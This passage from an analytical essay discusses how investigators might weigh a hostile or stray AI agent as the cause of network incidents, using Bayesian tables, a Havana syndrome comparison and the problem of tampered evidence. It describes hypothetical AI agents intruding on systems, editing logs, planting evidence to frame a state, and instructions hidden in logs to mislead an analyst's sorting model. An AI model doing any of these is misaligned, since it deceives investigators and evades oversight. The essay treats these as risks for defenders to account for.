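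Even a perfect record would go out of date, because the rate of AI incidents depends on how many agents are at work, how capable they are and how well their developers confine them, all of which change within months. If incidents doubled every six months, the average rate over the past two years would be less than half the current rate and under a quarter of the rate six months from now. Better confinement could also bring the rate down quickly, in which case extending the trend would overestimate it.

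The prior should also be higher for a department that runs its own agents, or for a public statistics site of the kind OpenAI's agents searched in 2026, than for a weapons network with no internet connection. Analysts who raise the prior because the target is a statistics site must not also count the target as a clue.

Since nobody can defend a single figure, analysts could repeat the calculation with several. This table does so for the river archive.

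| Prior for the AI explanation | After speed and target | After all three clues | After all three, if a state could forge the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 85% | 26% |
| 1% | 38% | 98% | 78% |
| 10% | 87% | 99.8% | 97% |

With only the first two clues, the estimate depends mostly on the analyst's prior, so analysts who report 38% should admit that a colleague could reasonably say 6% or 87%. A match that nobody could forge brings their estimates close together, but they diverge again if forgery is possible.

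### Should it be on every list?

The best argument for always listing the AI explanation is that investigators who leave it out may not notice the omission. If the investigators of the river archive had considered only a state, criminals and a fault, the same three clues would have put the probability of a state at 51% and of criminals at 49%. The only sign that the true explanation was missing would have been that all three clues were very improbable under every explanation they had considered, and the final percentages do not show that.

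Listing a hostile AI as a possible explanation also takes little effort. It prompts an investigator to ask AI developers to preserve their logs and to save whatever the department's own AI agents had read, both of which may disappear within weeks. Officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted very different responses to a state and to an AI, so a government that considers an AI late may already have responded in the wrong way.

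The argument against looking for hostile AI is that searches for a rare cause mostly produce false alarms. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 unexplained incidents, and AI agents caused ten of them. A test that catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags a tenth of the others would raise 108 alarms, 99 of them false. After the first fifty, officials might ignore the next alarm.

Splitting an explanation into parts can make it seem more probable. Mandel and colleagues cite experiments in which undergraduates estimated the chance of terrorism by al-Qaeda and by others separately, and their totals averaged 2.4 times the estimates for terrorism as a whole. Listing a hijacked, a misaligned and a hostile AI separately could inflate the probability given to AI in the same way. Making the probabilities add up to 100% limits this effect, but analysts should also check what probability they would give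 AI as a single explanation.

"An AI did it" also fits almost any evidence, because an agent can be fast or slow, skilled or clumsy, and can pick a target for no reason that a person would recognise. This makes it dangerously easy to overrate in an analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which favours explanations with little evidence against them. It is also convenient for a state that wants to deny an attack, or for a department that doesn't want to admit that its own badly written script caused the incident.

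On balance, a hostile AI belongs on the list of possible explanations for any incident in which software took a series of steps that look deliberate, as long as analysts make the explanation specific enough to be disproved. For example, if an agent from a developer's test entered the archive while looking for river data, a log should show requests for a certain kind of file at known times. If the developer searches complete records and finds no such requests, that version becomes much less likely. Raising an alarm should require much stronger evidence than keeping the explanation on the list.

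### Ten years of disagreement over Havana syndrome

Havana syndrome shows how long an anomaly can remain unresolved by American agencies. Since 2016, first in Cuba and then elsewhere, American officials have reported sudden headaches, dizziness and other symptoms. Some suspected a foreign weapon. By December 2026, more than 1,400 federal officials had reported symptoms, according to CBS News' *Lawmakers allege federal agencies downplayed medical symptoms of "Havana syndrome"*.

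In a joint assessment published in March 2023, five of the seven participating intelligence agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, one said "unlikely" and one abstained. By January 2025 two agencies had changed their judgments. One saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new kind of weapon on a small number of people. The other saw a roughly even chance that someone had developed such a weapon, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in these cases. The remaining five still said "very unlikely", which under Directive 203 can mean a chance of up to one in five.

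On 11 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing intelligence director, withdrew both assessments. Her office said the assessments had selectively excluded evidence, mischaracterised sources "to suppress alternative analyses" and relied on an unethical medical study (Nava 2026, *Outgoing DNI Tulsi Gabbard rescinds ‘ethically flawed’ Biden-era Havana Syndrome findings*). A government task force was still working in July and had brought in a phone-tracking company, according to Biddle (2026, *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies*).

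On 8 December, after a four-year investigation, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) released a report on what it called the agencies' mishandling of the cases. Scribner (2026), in *“Ray guns,” Salem witch trials and a mocking happy hour*, describes it as a Republican report whose investigators allege that the CIA distorted medical evidence.

If the allegations are true, the agencies broke several of Directive 203's rules, including those on alternatives and the quality of sources. The directive also forbids shaping analysis to suit a political agenda. The agencies wrote the assessments under one president, and the officials who withdrew them were appointed by the next president or belonged to that president's party. Neither the withdrawal nor the allegations show that a foreign weapon exists or establish another explanation.

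The dispute has lasted partly because the evidence fits the competing explanations almost equally well. Many illnesses cause headaches and dizziness, so a report of them is only slightly more probable if there was a weapon. When every likelihood ratio is close to one, analysts end up near their priors, and more reports of the same kind do not bring them closer to agreement. The 1,400 cases may also have several causes, in which case a single verdict on all of them would be misleading.

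Unexplained AI incidents could easily go the same way. If agencies pooled a few hundred strange intrusions and asked whether "rogue AI" was behind them, the agencies that already believed it and those that doubted it could argue for years. Investigators have one advantage over the doctors, which is that computers can keep an exact record of what happened to them, provided somebody copies it before the system deletes it.

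### When the suspect can reach the evidence

Both ACH and the Bayesian calculation assume that the suspect did not choose the evidence. An AI agent with administrator access to a network may be able to edit the logs that investigators rely on. Suppose investigators find a hacking tool known to belong to one state. If, to use invented figures, the tool appears in 20% of that state's intrusions and 0.1% of intrusions by stray AI agents, finding it is 200 times as probable if the state is guilty. If AI agents could and would plant the tool in 10% of their intrusions, the ratio would fall to two.

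Most stray agents would have no reason to plant false evidence, so investigators should not discount every log as possibly faked. The risk of planted evidence is greatest with a hostile AI, which would have the strongest motive to frame somebody else. Ordinary evidence is therefore least able to confirm or exclude this explanation.

A clean log is not evidence of a very capable AI if the log would look the same whether there was no intruder or a perfect one. In that case, the probability of the hostile explanation stays at its small prior, and the possibility that an AI deleted evidence does not raise it.

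Analysts' own AI tools create a second weakness. An investigator with millions of log entries will probably use an AI model to sort them, as Hugging Face did. The model then selects which rows enter the matrix. If it omits the one entry that counts against an explanation, analysts who score the matrix carefully and honestly can still reach the wrong conclusion. The omission might be a simple mistake, or an intruder might have hidden instructions to the model in the logs. In the worst case, the sorting model is a copy of the model under suspicion and shares whatever caused that model to misbehave.

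Investigators can reduce this risk by checking important findings against the raw logs or with an unrelated model. They should also write their list of explanations before any model suggests one.

A stronger remedy is evidence the suspect could not have tampered with, such as a copy of the logs on storage that nobody can overwrite, a telephone company's traffic records, a cloud provider's bills or an interview with the person on duty. In the river archive case, the possibility of a forged match had reduced the probability of the AI explanation to 78%. Suppose a cloud provider's billing records then show that the machine that contacted the archive was running the developer's test at the time. If this finding is 90% probable under the AI explanation and 2% probable under any other, the probability of the AI explanation rises to 99%.

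That gain depends on the forger being unable to alter the bills. A state that had broken into both the developer and the cloud provider could have altered both sets of records, and the second set would then add almost no evidence to the first. Before counting a new record as independent, investigators should find out who could have changed it, including any AI system with access to it.
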